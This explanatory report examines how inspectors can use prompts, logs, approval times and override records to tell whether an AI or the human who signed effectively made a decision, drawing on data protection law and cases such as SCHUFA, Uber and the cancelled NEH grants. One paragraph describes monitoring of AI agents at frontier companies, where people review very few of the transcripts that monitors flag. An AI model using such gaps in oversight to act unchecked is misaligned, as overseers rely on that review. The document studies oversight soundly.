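# How internal records can show that an AI, and not the person who signed, made a decision

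## What does it mean to say that an AI effectively made a decision?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, who qualifies for a welfare payment, and which applicants to interview for a job. Many of them have a person approve each recommendation, and say that the AI advises while a human decides. Sometimes this is true, because the person reads the file, checks the recommendation against it, and is free to send out a different answer. Genuine human judgment, in this sense, requires that a person with the power to change the outcome considered the case and settled it. But a person can also approve a recommendation without considering the case, which is called a nominal sign-off, or rubber stamp.

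People who receive a decision cannot tell whether an AI or the person who signed the letter made it, because the letter and the name at the bottom look the same either way. An inspector, either a person or an AI system, might be able to tell if given permission to read the organisation's internal records, such as its emails, drafts, chatbot prompts and approval times.

The usual phrase for these arrangements, "human in the loop", is of little use to an inspector. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that it reassures people while obscuring what the human does, much as "greenwashing" obscures a company's environmental record. They prefer to ask who is involved, what that person can see, when the person can intervene, and whether that has any effect. The answers can differ from one part of a decision to another, which is a good reason to examine each part separately.

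### Five roles in one refusal

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system reads each application, recommends granting or refusing it, and drafts a letter with reasons. A caseworker sees the recommendation and approves or changes it. In an ordinary month, caseworkers approve 1,000 refusals that the AI recommended, and each letter goes out under a caseworker's name.

The AI proposed the outcome of all 1,000 refusals, and the office would readily admit it. That alone does little to show who made the decisions, because a junior clerk also proposes outcomes for a superior to decide.

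Whoever wrote the reasons for a decision (the rationale) did not necessarily make the decision. A caseworker who has read the file and made up their mind may let a chatbot word the letter. A caseworker may also write, in their own words, a justification for a refusal they never examined.

Who effectively made a decision also depends on who had the power to change the outcome, and an organisation chart can be badly wrong about that. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes a case from Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that governed how much support they received. Advisors had formal authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some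 local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

A person can have the power to override a system and still not weigh the case. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax-office income data with what claimants had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override the system, but many processed the notices without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

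The last role is that of the person who signed. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a person as "in the loop" of a decision process if and only if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A compulsory sign-off meets this condition however routine it has become, because no letter goes out without the click. The caseworkers are therefore causally necessary to all 1,000 refusals, even though they may have thought about none of them. Baum and Laux compare this position to a gate and contrast it with a switch, a person who can step in and alter a process that would otherwise run without them. A team leader who can recall letters, but need not approve them, would be a switch.

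### A working definition

An AI effectively made a decision if its output determined the outcome and nobody with the power to change that outcome considered the case.

An AI effectively made a decision if its output determined the outcome and nobody with the power to change that outcome used their own judgment on the case. If a caseworker reads the application, agrees with the AI and approves its letter word for word, the caseworker decided, even though the AI proposed the outcome and wrote every sentence. If the caseworker approves the letter blindly but the team leader reads the file and thinks it through before the letter is sent, the team leader decided, even though the caseworker signed. If the caseworker studies the file carefully but management forbids overrides, the AI effectively decided, unless someone with the power to change the outcome also considered the case. If a caseworker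 changes refusals to grants at random, the caseworker has not exercised judgment, but the AI did not decide those cases either.

Some definitions are stricter. The EDPS holds that when an operator accepts an output primarily because an automated system produced it, the process becomes "equivalent to an automated one". A caseworker who reads the file, has doubts and then defers to the machine would meet the working definition of human judgment but not the EDPS's. The EDPS links its view to "quasi-automation", which Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* defines as including humans only as basic rubber-stampers. There are arguments for both definitions, but the working definition has a practical advantage for inspectors because it is somewhat easier to investigate whether anyone considered a case than why they agreed.

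It can be hard to tell whether an official considered a case when an AI summarised it for them. Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, reported on two AI tools that the UK Home Office uses in every asylum decision in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026). One tool summarises the claimant's case and the other searches policy. The group found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. An official could weigh a case conscientiously but still be weighing only the AI's version of it. Whether that counts as considering the case depends on whether the official went back to the underlying material, so an inspector would want to check that.

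### Who needs to know

Regulators need an answer because data protection law depends on it. UK law treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires an active contribution and more than a token gesture. EU guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), warn that an organisation cannot escape the rules by "fabricating human involvement". To enforce either rule, regulators need some way to recognise fabricated involvement.

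A court may face the same question when a refused applicant sues, and it cannot settle the question by looking at how the system is labelled. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, examines public decisions on migration and asylum and argues that current legal categories fit poorly where a system assists officials without replacing them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of the "moral crumple zone", where an organisation places people in a chain of decisions merely to absorb liability for outcomes they do not meaningfully control. If the caseworkers in the benefits office had no real power to overrule the AI, a court that looked only at signatures would hold the wrong people responsible.

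Checking would be hardest for the parties to an agreement limiting how much authority anyone may hand to AI, since each would be checking on a rival. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, records that the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom have affirmed human control over nuclear use, and that India and Pakistan have issued similar statements. However, they have no agreed definitions, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each nation might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control, but this only works if that nation can check whether they do. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025)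 considers such agreements unlikely because verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive measures.

A similar problem arises in civilian work at AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) tracks how these companies delegate their own research to AI agents. People still make the consequential choices, such as whether to deploy a model, but they review very little of the work that leads to those choices. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50. The paper recommends that companies list the decisions they reserve for humans. It also recommends that they report how often human approvers reject flawed proposals, which testers plant to test whether the approvers form their own judgment.

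### What an inspector can look at

An inspector at the benefits office would have several kinds of records, each more relevant to some of the five roles than to others.

| Record | Role it bears on | What an inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|
| AI output log | Who proposed the outcome | What the AI recommended, and when |
| Prompts and chatbot logs | Who proposed; who wrote the reasons | Whether staff asked for a decision or only for better wording |
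| Drafts and edit history | Who wrote the reasons | Which sentences a person added or altered |
| System permissions, targets, managers' emails | Who had power to change the outcome | Whether overriding was possible in practice |
| Override history | Who had power; who weighed the case | The override rate: the share of AI recommendations that staff changed or rejected |
| Access log | Who weighed the case | Which account opened which file, and when |
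| Approval times | Who weighed the case | How long a case was on screen before approval |
| Stated reasons | Who wrote the reasons; who weighed the case | Whether the text fits this applicant or any applicant |
| Approval entry | Who signed | Whose account approved the refusal |

OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes how journalists at Cascade PBS and KNKX filed public records requests for two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities in Washington State. Most of the logs they received showed staff using the chatbot for mundane tasks, such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets, summarising meeting notes and softening the tone of emails.

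The signature, the proposal and often the authorship of the reasons leave fairly direct traces in the records, but weighing the case does not. An inspector has to infer whether anyone thought about the case from recorded acts, such as opening a file, waiting four minutes or clicking a button. If a file stayed open for four minutes, the caseworker may have been reading it or talking on the phone. Baum and Laux make the general point that two people in identical causal positions may differ fundamentally in whether they formed a judgment independently of the system.

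Patterns across many cases have the same weakness. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. The EDPS says the figure may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgment was. Asking the officers might not resolve this, because people can come to accept recommendations without deciding to. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a "zone of indifference" in which people accept decisions without further scrutiny.

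An organisation can narrow the gap by keeping better records. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) sets out a format that records, for every override, the AI's original output, the changes, the reviewer's identity and reasons, the time, and whether the reviewer reworded the AI's decision or replaced it with a different one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI in software development, proposes that reviewers write down a judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. In the benefits office, a caseworker's note saying "grant", entered before the AI's "refuse" appeared, would be about as close as a record can get to direct evidence that the caseworker weighed the decision. Without such notes, the inspector has to rely on inference.

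### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Suppose the inspector is interested in very fast approvals, say those under a minute. The standard calculation for this kind of inference uses three quantities.

The base rate is how common nominal sign-off is before anyone looks at approval times. The false-positive rate is the share of carefully considered cases that the test wrongly flags because they took less than a minute. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears with nominal sign-off than with genuine judgment. A sign is informative if its ratio is well above 1, but a ratio of 1 provides no evidence either way. The caseworker's name at the bottom of the letter has a ratio of 1 because it appears on all 1,000 refusals, whether or not anyone weighed them.

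The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule that connects these quantities, a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of the 1,000 refusals were nominal sign-offs and 800 were genuine decisions. The base rate of nominal sign-offs is then 20%, and the prior odds are 1 to 4. If 60% of nominal sign-offs took under a minute, against 10% of genuine decisions, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 10 = 6. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 1/4 × 6 = 1.5, or posterior odds of 3 to 2, so the probability that a refusal approved in under a minute was a nominal sign-off is 60%. Counting cases gives the same answer, since 120 nominal sign-offs (60% of 200) and 80 genuine decisions (10% of 800)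 were fast, and 120 out of 200 is 60%.

The chance of a fast approval given genuine judgment is different from the chance of genuine judgment given a fast approval. Many people would have confused the two and guessed 90%, reasoning that a test with a 10% false-positive rate must be right nine times in ten. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a suspect's blood matches blood from a crime scene, and 5% of unconnected people would match by coincidence. If the prior probability that the suspect left the blood was 1%, the match raises it to about 17%, whereas the fallacy would give 95%.

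The probability that a sign-off was nominal depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody in a real office knows at the outset. If only 50 of the 1,000 refusals were nominal, the same sign with the same likelihood ratio would pick out 30 nominal sign-offs and 95 genuine decisions, and a fast approval would have a 24% chance of being nominal. An inspector also has to estimate the likelihood ratio, ideally from cases where the truth is known. When frequencies are missing, legal probabilists rely on experience and common sense, and may use a range instead of a single figure. An inspector who knew only that the base rate was between 5% and 20% would have to report a probability between 24% and 60% that any given fast approval was nominal.

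## What do existing laws require of the human who signs?

Data protection law has the most developed tests of whether a person really took part in a decision, and the UK's version is the most detailed.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

*Data protection and privacy*, Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, added article 22A to the UK GDPR, the UK's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Under this article, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The article covers decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as refusing someone a benefit.

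The Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful, so a future government could change the answer for a whole class of cases without a new Act.

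Failing the test does not by itself make a decision unlawful in the UK. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes how, since 5 February 2026, organisations may fully automate most significant decisions if they apply safeguards. They must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention to those who want it. The rules are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which a benefits office may well hold. An office that mistook rubber-stamping for real involvement would probably break the law by leaving out safeguards it thought it did not need.

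The ICO explains how it reads "meaningful" in draft guidance dated 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making). According to the draft, the person involved should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
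- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The person should meet these criteria every time they make a decision about someone. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. If caseworkers at the benefits office blindly approved all of the month's 1,000 refusals and a team leader studied 50 of them thoroughly, the other 950 would still be solely automated.

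The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. A bank fails the test if a person looks at its automated credit limits only when a customer complains. Designing the system or merely typing in the data does not count as involvement. But the ICO does not object to a machine supplying all the facts. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement.

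Three of the five criteria (influence, authority and training) concern the reviewer's position, and an organisation can prove them for thousands of cases at once with system permissions, job descriptions and training records. The reviewer must meet the other two, reviewing the decision and taking the data into account, in every case, so each case needs its own evidence. An office with excellent records of authority and training could still fail the test on every refusal.

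The draft advises organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved, but sets no format. A box marked "reviewed" would arguably follow this advice but prove almost nothing. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit material, is more useful to an inspector. The ICO expects organisations to log each override with the reasons, record what reviewers considered when making their final decision, and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

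The ICO has not yet finalised the guidance. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO is keeping the previous version available until it finishes the new one. The five criteria could change, but article 22A is already in force.

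UK intelligence services face a much weaker test under the same Act. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to "accept, reject or influence the decision". A process would pass if a person could reject the decision, even if they never thought about doing so. An inspector could therefore apply this test by checking system permissions alone.

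### When only the rejections are rubber-stamped

The ICO has already compared what employers say about human involvement with what they do. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the ICO engaged with over 30 employers about automated recruitment and published its findings on the same day as the draft guidance.

Automated recruitment tools commonly give each candidate a "fit" score based on written applications and skills tests, using weights that the recruiter has set for traits such as adaptability. Employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand who advanced. Most employers therefore believed that the tools only supported decisions, but the ICO found evidence that employers were using them to make solely automated decisions.

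When there were many applicants, employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of candidates who scored near the bottom.

In the ICO's case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can also open every candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all of the scores. In practice, the manager prioritises the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as rubber-stamped, and therefore as solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject each candidate. The manager would have properly weighed a successful candidate's score, profile and answers.

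The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides whether to progress or reject each candidate. This recruiter meets the standard because they weighed the applications that the tool had marked down. The software, the authority to decide and the final click could be identical in both workplaces.

In the case study, an inspector who sampled only the people hired would have found careful work and might have cleared the employer. The sample needs to include candidates the system scored badly, and the inspector should report on them separately, because an average across all candidates would hide the problem. Similarly, if caseworkers at the benefits office study the applications they grant, that is little evidence that they study the 1,000 they refuse.

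The study doesn't show how often sign-off is nominal. The ICO reports its findings on human involvement in words such as "most" and "frequently" rather than counts, and some 30 employers would be too few to represent UK recruitment anyway. The study does give a good reason to distrust what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey of organisations using AI in which 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. It also cites a figure of just 1% for UK businesses handling digitised personal data that reported automated decision-making in 2024, which the ICO takes to mean that many systems keep some human involvement. But most employers in the recruitment study also believed they had human involvement. Some recruiters do admit to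 full automation, though. In a survey of 1,000 HR and talent professionals that the recruitment study quotes, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

The ICO lets employers either have someone meaningfully consider every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. An employer that chose the second option could stop pretending to review the red candidates, provided it told them about the automated decision and gave them a way to contest it.

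### The EU and the score that settles the outcome

EU law is stricter. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. According to Rijo, EU regulators read this as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it. If no exception applies and the human sign-off is found to be nominal, the decision itself is unlawful.

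Article 22 may change. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn it into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would explicitly allow an organisation to automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), considered who makes a decision when one company produces a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. When she asked for the data it held on her, SCHUFA told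 her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

If SCHUFA was right, the woman could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case to the CJEU pointed out this gap, and the CJEU agreed that treating the score as mere preparation would risk circumventing article 22. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract.

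The evidence for "draws strongly" was a pattern of outcomes. An insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The CJEU took this from the German court's description of how lenders use the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so "almost all" is not a measured rate and gives an inspector no threshold to apply.

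The SCHUFA test differs from the working definition in the first section because it concerns the influence of the score, so a lender could fail it while paying attention. If a loan officer reads every file carefully but still refuses nearly everyone with a low score, perhaps because low scores do predict default, the score would probably still count as a decision. It is unclear how far the ruling applies to an organisation that runs its own AI, like the benefits office. The CJEU was worried about a gap between two companies, and there is no such gap when a single organisation holds both the AI's reasoning and the final decision. The main question there would still be whether the caseworker's involvement was meaningful.

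### Uber's review team in Cracow

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with a claim of human review more directly on 4 April 2023. Uber had told several drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. The deactivations cost them significant income. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the drivers argued that software alone had made these decisions. Uber replied that one or more people in its Cracow risk team had investigated each case manually after the system flagged possible fraud.

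The court found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, an English summary of the ruling. There had been no personal contact with the drivers, and the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after an initial warning and a temporary block. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* says the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop".

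Uber lost this point because it could not back up its account of the reviews. That fits the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires an organisation to be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully. Case notes, messages to drivers, or examples of the team clearing someone the software had flagged would all have helped. A court decides who has proved their case, but an inspector trying to find out what happened should be more cautious about treating missing records as evidence of nominal sign-off, because a conscientious reviewer in an office with poor records may leave no more trace than a careless one.

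In a second Uber case, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026 over accounts that the authority said software had deactivated between 2018 and 2022 because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The French regulator, the CNIL, cooperated in the investigation, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) cites a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber has appealed and there is no final judgment, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

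The disagreement over permanent deactivations is easier to settle from records than the question about the Cracow team, because approval entries would show whether a person's account was involved in each deactivation. If one was, we would again face the harder question of whether that person did more than click.

### What a reviewer can add

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, groups the factors that contribute to good human involvement under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The factors include the reviewer's competence, workload and authority, the timing of the review, the order in which the screen presents information, and the effect of routine. The regulator says the document is not a checklist, since not every factor applies to every process.

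In the part on people, the regulator asks what a human can contribute that an algorithm cannot, such as information the algorithm lacks. An algorithm might treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when a reviewer would see at once that someone had misplaced a comma. A warehouse system might flag an employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, while a reviewer might notice that the employee had a dentist's appointment. The regulator asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, whether they can get it if not, and whether they can correct or disregard the algorithm's data. If reviewers are not free to judge whether other factors are relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated.

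This goes further than asking whether the reviewer read the file. If caseworkers at the benefits office could see only the AI's summary and the data it had used, they might consider each case carefully and still miss the mistakes a human is there to catch. An inspector could look for case notes that mention something the AI did not have, such as a phone call to the applicant. A lack of such notes would not prove much, because many cases are straightforward and the regulator warns that asking people for more information can be intrusive.

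Pressure from the organisation also matters. In one example, an intermediary handling insurance claims tells both the algorithm's designers and the reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. The reviewers might read every claim, but their instructions would limit what they could decide, and the evidence of this would be in managers' emails. In another, a recruiter doubts an applicant's leadership qualities after an interview, sees that an algorithm has scored the applicant 9, and begins to doubt their own judgment, because an impression is harder to explain than a number. If the recruiter then deferred to the score, the record would show agreement with the algorithm and leave out the recruiter's disagreement.

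### California and Australia

California's privacy regulator finalised rules with a comparable definition in July 2025, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The rules cover automated decision-making technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

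A manager who only glanced at the red candidates would fail the second element, which requires analysis. California's wording is close to the ICO's criteria, but California puts the requirement to analyse in the rules themselves, whereas the UK statute uses only the word "meaningful" and leaves the detail to guidance.

Australian courts have considered whether a decision exists at all if nobody thought about it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer had entered information into a template system, which generated a letter to Pintarich, a taxpayer. According to the letter, the tax office would accept a lump sum that included interest if he paid it by a certain date. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later asked for more interest and argued that it had never decided to waive it.

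A majority of the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office, holding that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but no officer had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to adapt to automated systems that produce outcomes without human thought.

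The majority's test is very close to asking whether a person weighed the case, but it has awkward consequences. In the Amsterdam case, a lack of evidence that anyone had properly considered the matter counted against Uber, whereas in *Pintarich*, evidence that nobody had considered it helped the tax office avoid being bound by its own letter. The two approaches would therefore give organisations different incentives, so an inspector should ask what an organisation stands to gain before accepting its account of how much its staff thought about a case.

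| Test | What the human must do | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| UK article 22A, as the ICO's draft reads it | Understand the system, have authority to change the outcome, and review the relevant data in every case before the decision applies | Training records and permissions; access logs and case notes for each decision |
| UK rule for intelligence services | Have an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | System permissions |
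| GDPR article 22 and EU guidelines | Carry out more than a token review, considering all relevant data | Access logs, case notes, and overrides with reasons |
| SCHUFA ruling | Avoid drawing strongly on another company's score | Scores matched with outcomes; the lender's internal rules |
| Amsterdam Uber ruling | Carry out a review that is more than symbolic | Investigation notes, messages to drivers, and cases where reviewers cleared a driver |
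| Dutch consultation document | Weigh individual circumstances, with room to consider information the algorithm lacked | Notes of outside information, corrections to data, and managers' instructions |
| California's rules | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Training records, permissions, access logs and written analysis |
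| *Pintarich* | Reach a conclusion that the organisation then expresses | A dated note of the conclusion; the log showing how the system generated the letter |

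## What do prompts, drafts and leftover chatbot text prove?

A record of someone asking an AI a question and then using its answer is among the most direct evidence an inspector could find, but it can still leave open who made the decision. The best public example is an American lawsuit over cancelled research grants, in which the judge had the prompt, the AI's answers, the officials' emails and their sworn testimony.

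### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholarship, archives, museums and public programmes. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grantees received notices cancelling grants worth over $100 million in total. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), the Authors Guild and others sued. In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the cancellations were unlawful. She decided the case without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. The government appealed in July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, so her legal conclusions may not be final.

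The NEH normally awards grants after expert panels, staff and an advisory council have reviewed the applications. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants associated with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and NEH staff went through four years of awards and rated each one high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. They were officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that aimed to cut federal spending, and neither had any experience with government or grants.

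Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each of the 1,162 grants that staff had rated "not applicable". The full prompt is in the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). It began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Fox asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and followed by a brief explanation, and told ChatGPT to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". He did not define DEI in the prompt and admitted that he was unsure what ChatGPT understood by it.

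ChatGPT answered "yes" for an edition of ancient Rome's surviving inscribed laws, on the grounds that it would contribute to understanding Roman history and law. It also answered "yes" for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibit and for a plan to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It answered "yes" for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but "no" for a programme for veterans in West Texas.

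When a lawyer asked Cavanaugh whether the two officials had reviewed applications or other outside sources, he answered, "We did not." They had looked at the description in the spreadsheet, the size of the grant and whether any money was still unpaid.

Fox pasted ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". He added the grants that NEH staff had flagged, which brought the number marked as DEI to 1,057. He and Cavanaugh then reviewed about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and treated them as wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. About 1,477 grants were on the final cancellation lists. About 40 survived, many of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

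The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, tried to save more grants. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if its "DEI Rationale" made clear that it had no DEI component. But he added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox typed McDonald's signature on the notices and sent them from an email account outside the NEH's official system.

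### Three possible deciders

These records pointed to McDonald, to the two DOGE officials and to ChatGPT.

McDonald had the legal authority, and he testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon did not believe this and called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf". McDonald's own email contradicted his testimony, and he could not explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not. The day before that email, Fox had told him that "we" would carry out the plans by the end of the week, and that McDonald should let them know if he was "no longer interested".

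McDonald had formed a view on at least some of the grants and had argued for it, so he was not a typical rubber stamp. However, he lacked the power to change the outcome, like a caseworker at the benefits office who studies a file carefully but whose managers forbid overrides.

The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in how the grants were classified. This mattered because the US Constitution bars the government from withdrawing such grants out of dislike for the views the work expresses. McMahon rejected the argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could point to a grant where Fox had read ChatGPT's explanation, disagreed with it and let the grant continue. She compared the government to lawyers who file court papers containing AI-invented citations. Those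 lawyers could also say "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT", but courts still punish them.

McMahon held that Fox and Cavanaugh were the "de facto ultimate decisionmakers", which settles who was responsible, at least until the appeal. But they could be fully responsible without having weighed each grant, and she found no sign that anyone had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT effectively decided some of these cases under the working definition. The two officials barely considered them, if at all, but ChatGPT's output may not have determined the outcomes. A "yes" meant cancellation, since Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep. But a "no" did not help much, as only about one in ten of the roughly 400 grants that nobody had flagged survived. If ChatGPT had answered "no" for the Roman laws grant, Fox and Cavanaugh would probably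 have cancelled it anyway as a leftover from the Biden administration.

McMahon found that the DEI label was the only basis for cancelling the 1,057 grants that carried it. Most of them might still have been cancelled without the label, because the officials had a second reason in reserve. ChatGPT supplied the stated reason in hundreds of cases, but the officials' wish for what McDonald called "a clean slate" probably did more to determine the outcome. An inspector who finds that an AI's answer matches an outcome should therefore check what happened in cases where the AI gave the opposite answer.

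### What the first 27 documents left out

The government first gave the court 27 documents, all from the NEH, as its record of how it had reached the decision. They did not contain the criteria for choosing grants, the names of the people who applied those criteria, or any mention of ChatGPT.

In July 2025, when the record was still thin, McMahon held that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE had acted without authority. In December she ordered the government to produce more. According to the Clearinghouse, the missing records she identified included a shared, editable spreadsheet that had been the main tool for the review. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. It tried to withhold 96 others as privileged, but she ordered their release. With the fuller record, she ruled for the plaintiffs on the claim about DOGE's authority.

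An inspector who relied on the usual sources, the notices and an interview with the man named on them, would have missed ChatGPT's part. The notices gave grantees general reasons, such as the agency's changed priorities and the President's agenda, and contained none of ChatGPT's text. That text had been copied into an earlier working spreadsheet. McDonald, whose name was on the notices, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, nobody else at the NEH knew either.

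The exhibits that ACLS has published from the case are mostly spreadsheets, emails and transcripts of testimony. Several of the most revealing came from DOGE's side, including the spreadsheet of prompts and Fox's list of keywords for finding what he called the "Craziest Grants". An inspector should therefore ask for the records of everyone who worked on a decision, including people outside the office that signed it.

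### Krafton's chief executive

Chatbot records can also be evidence that a person made the decision. *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2026) concerned Unknown Worlds, a video game studio that the South Korean company Krafton had bought. Krafton had agreed to pay up to $250 million extra, known as an earnout, if the studio met certain targets.

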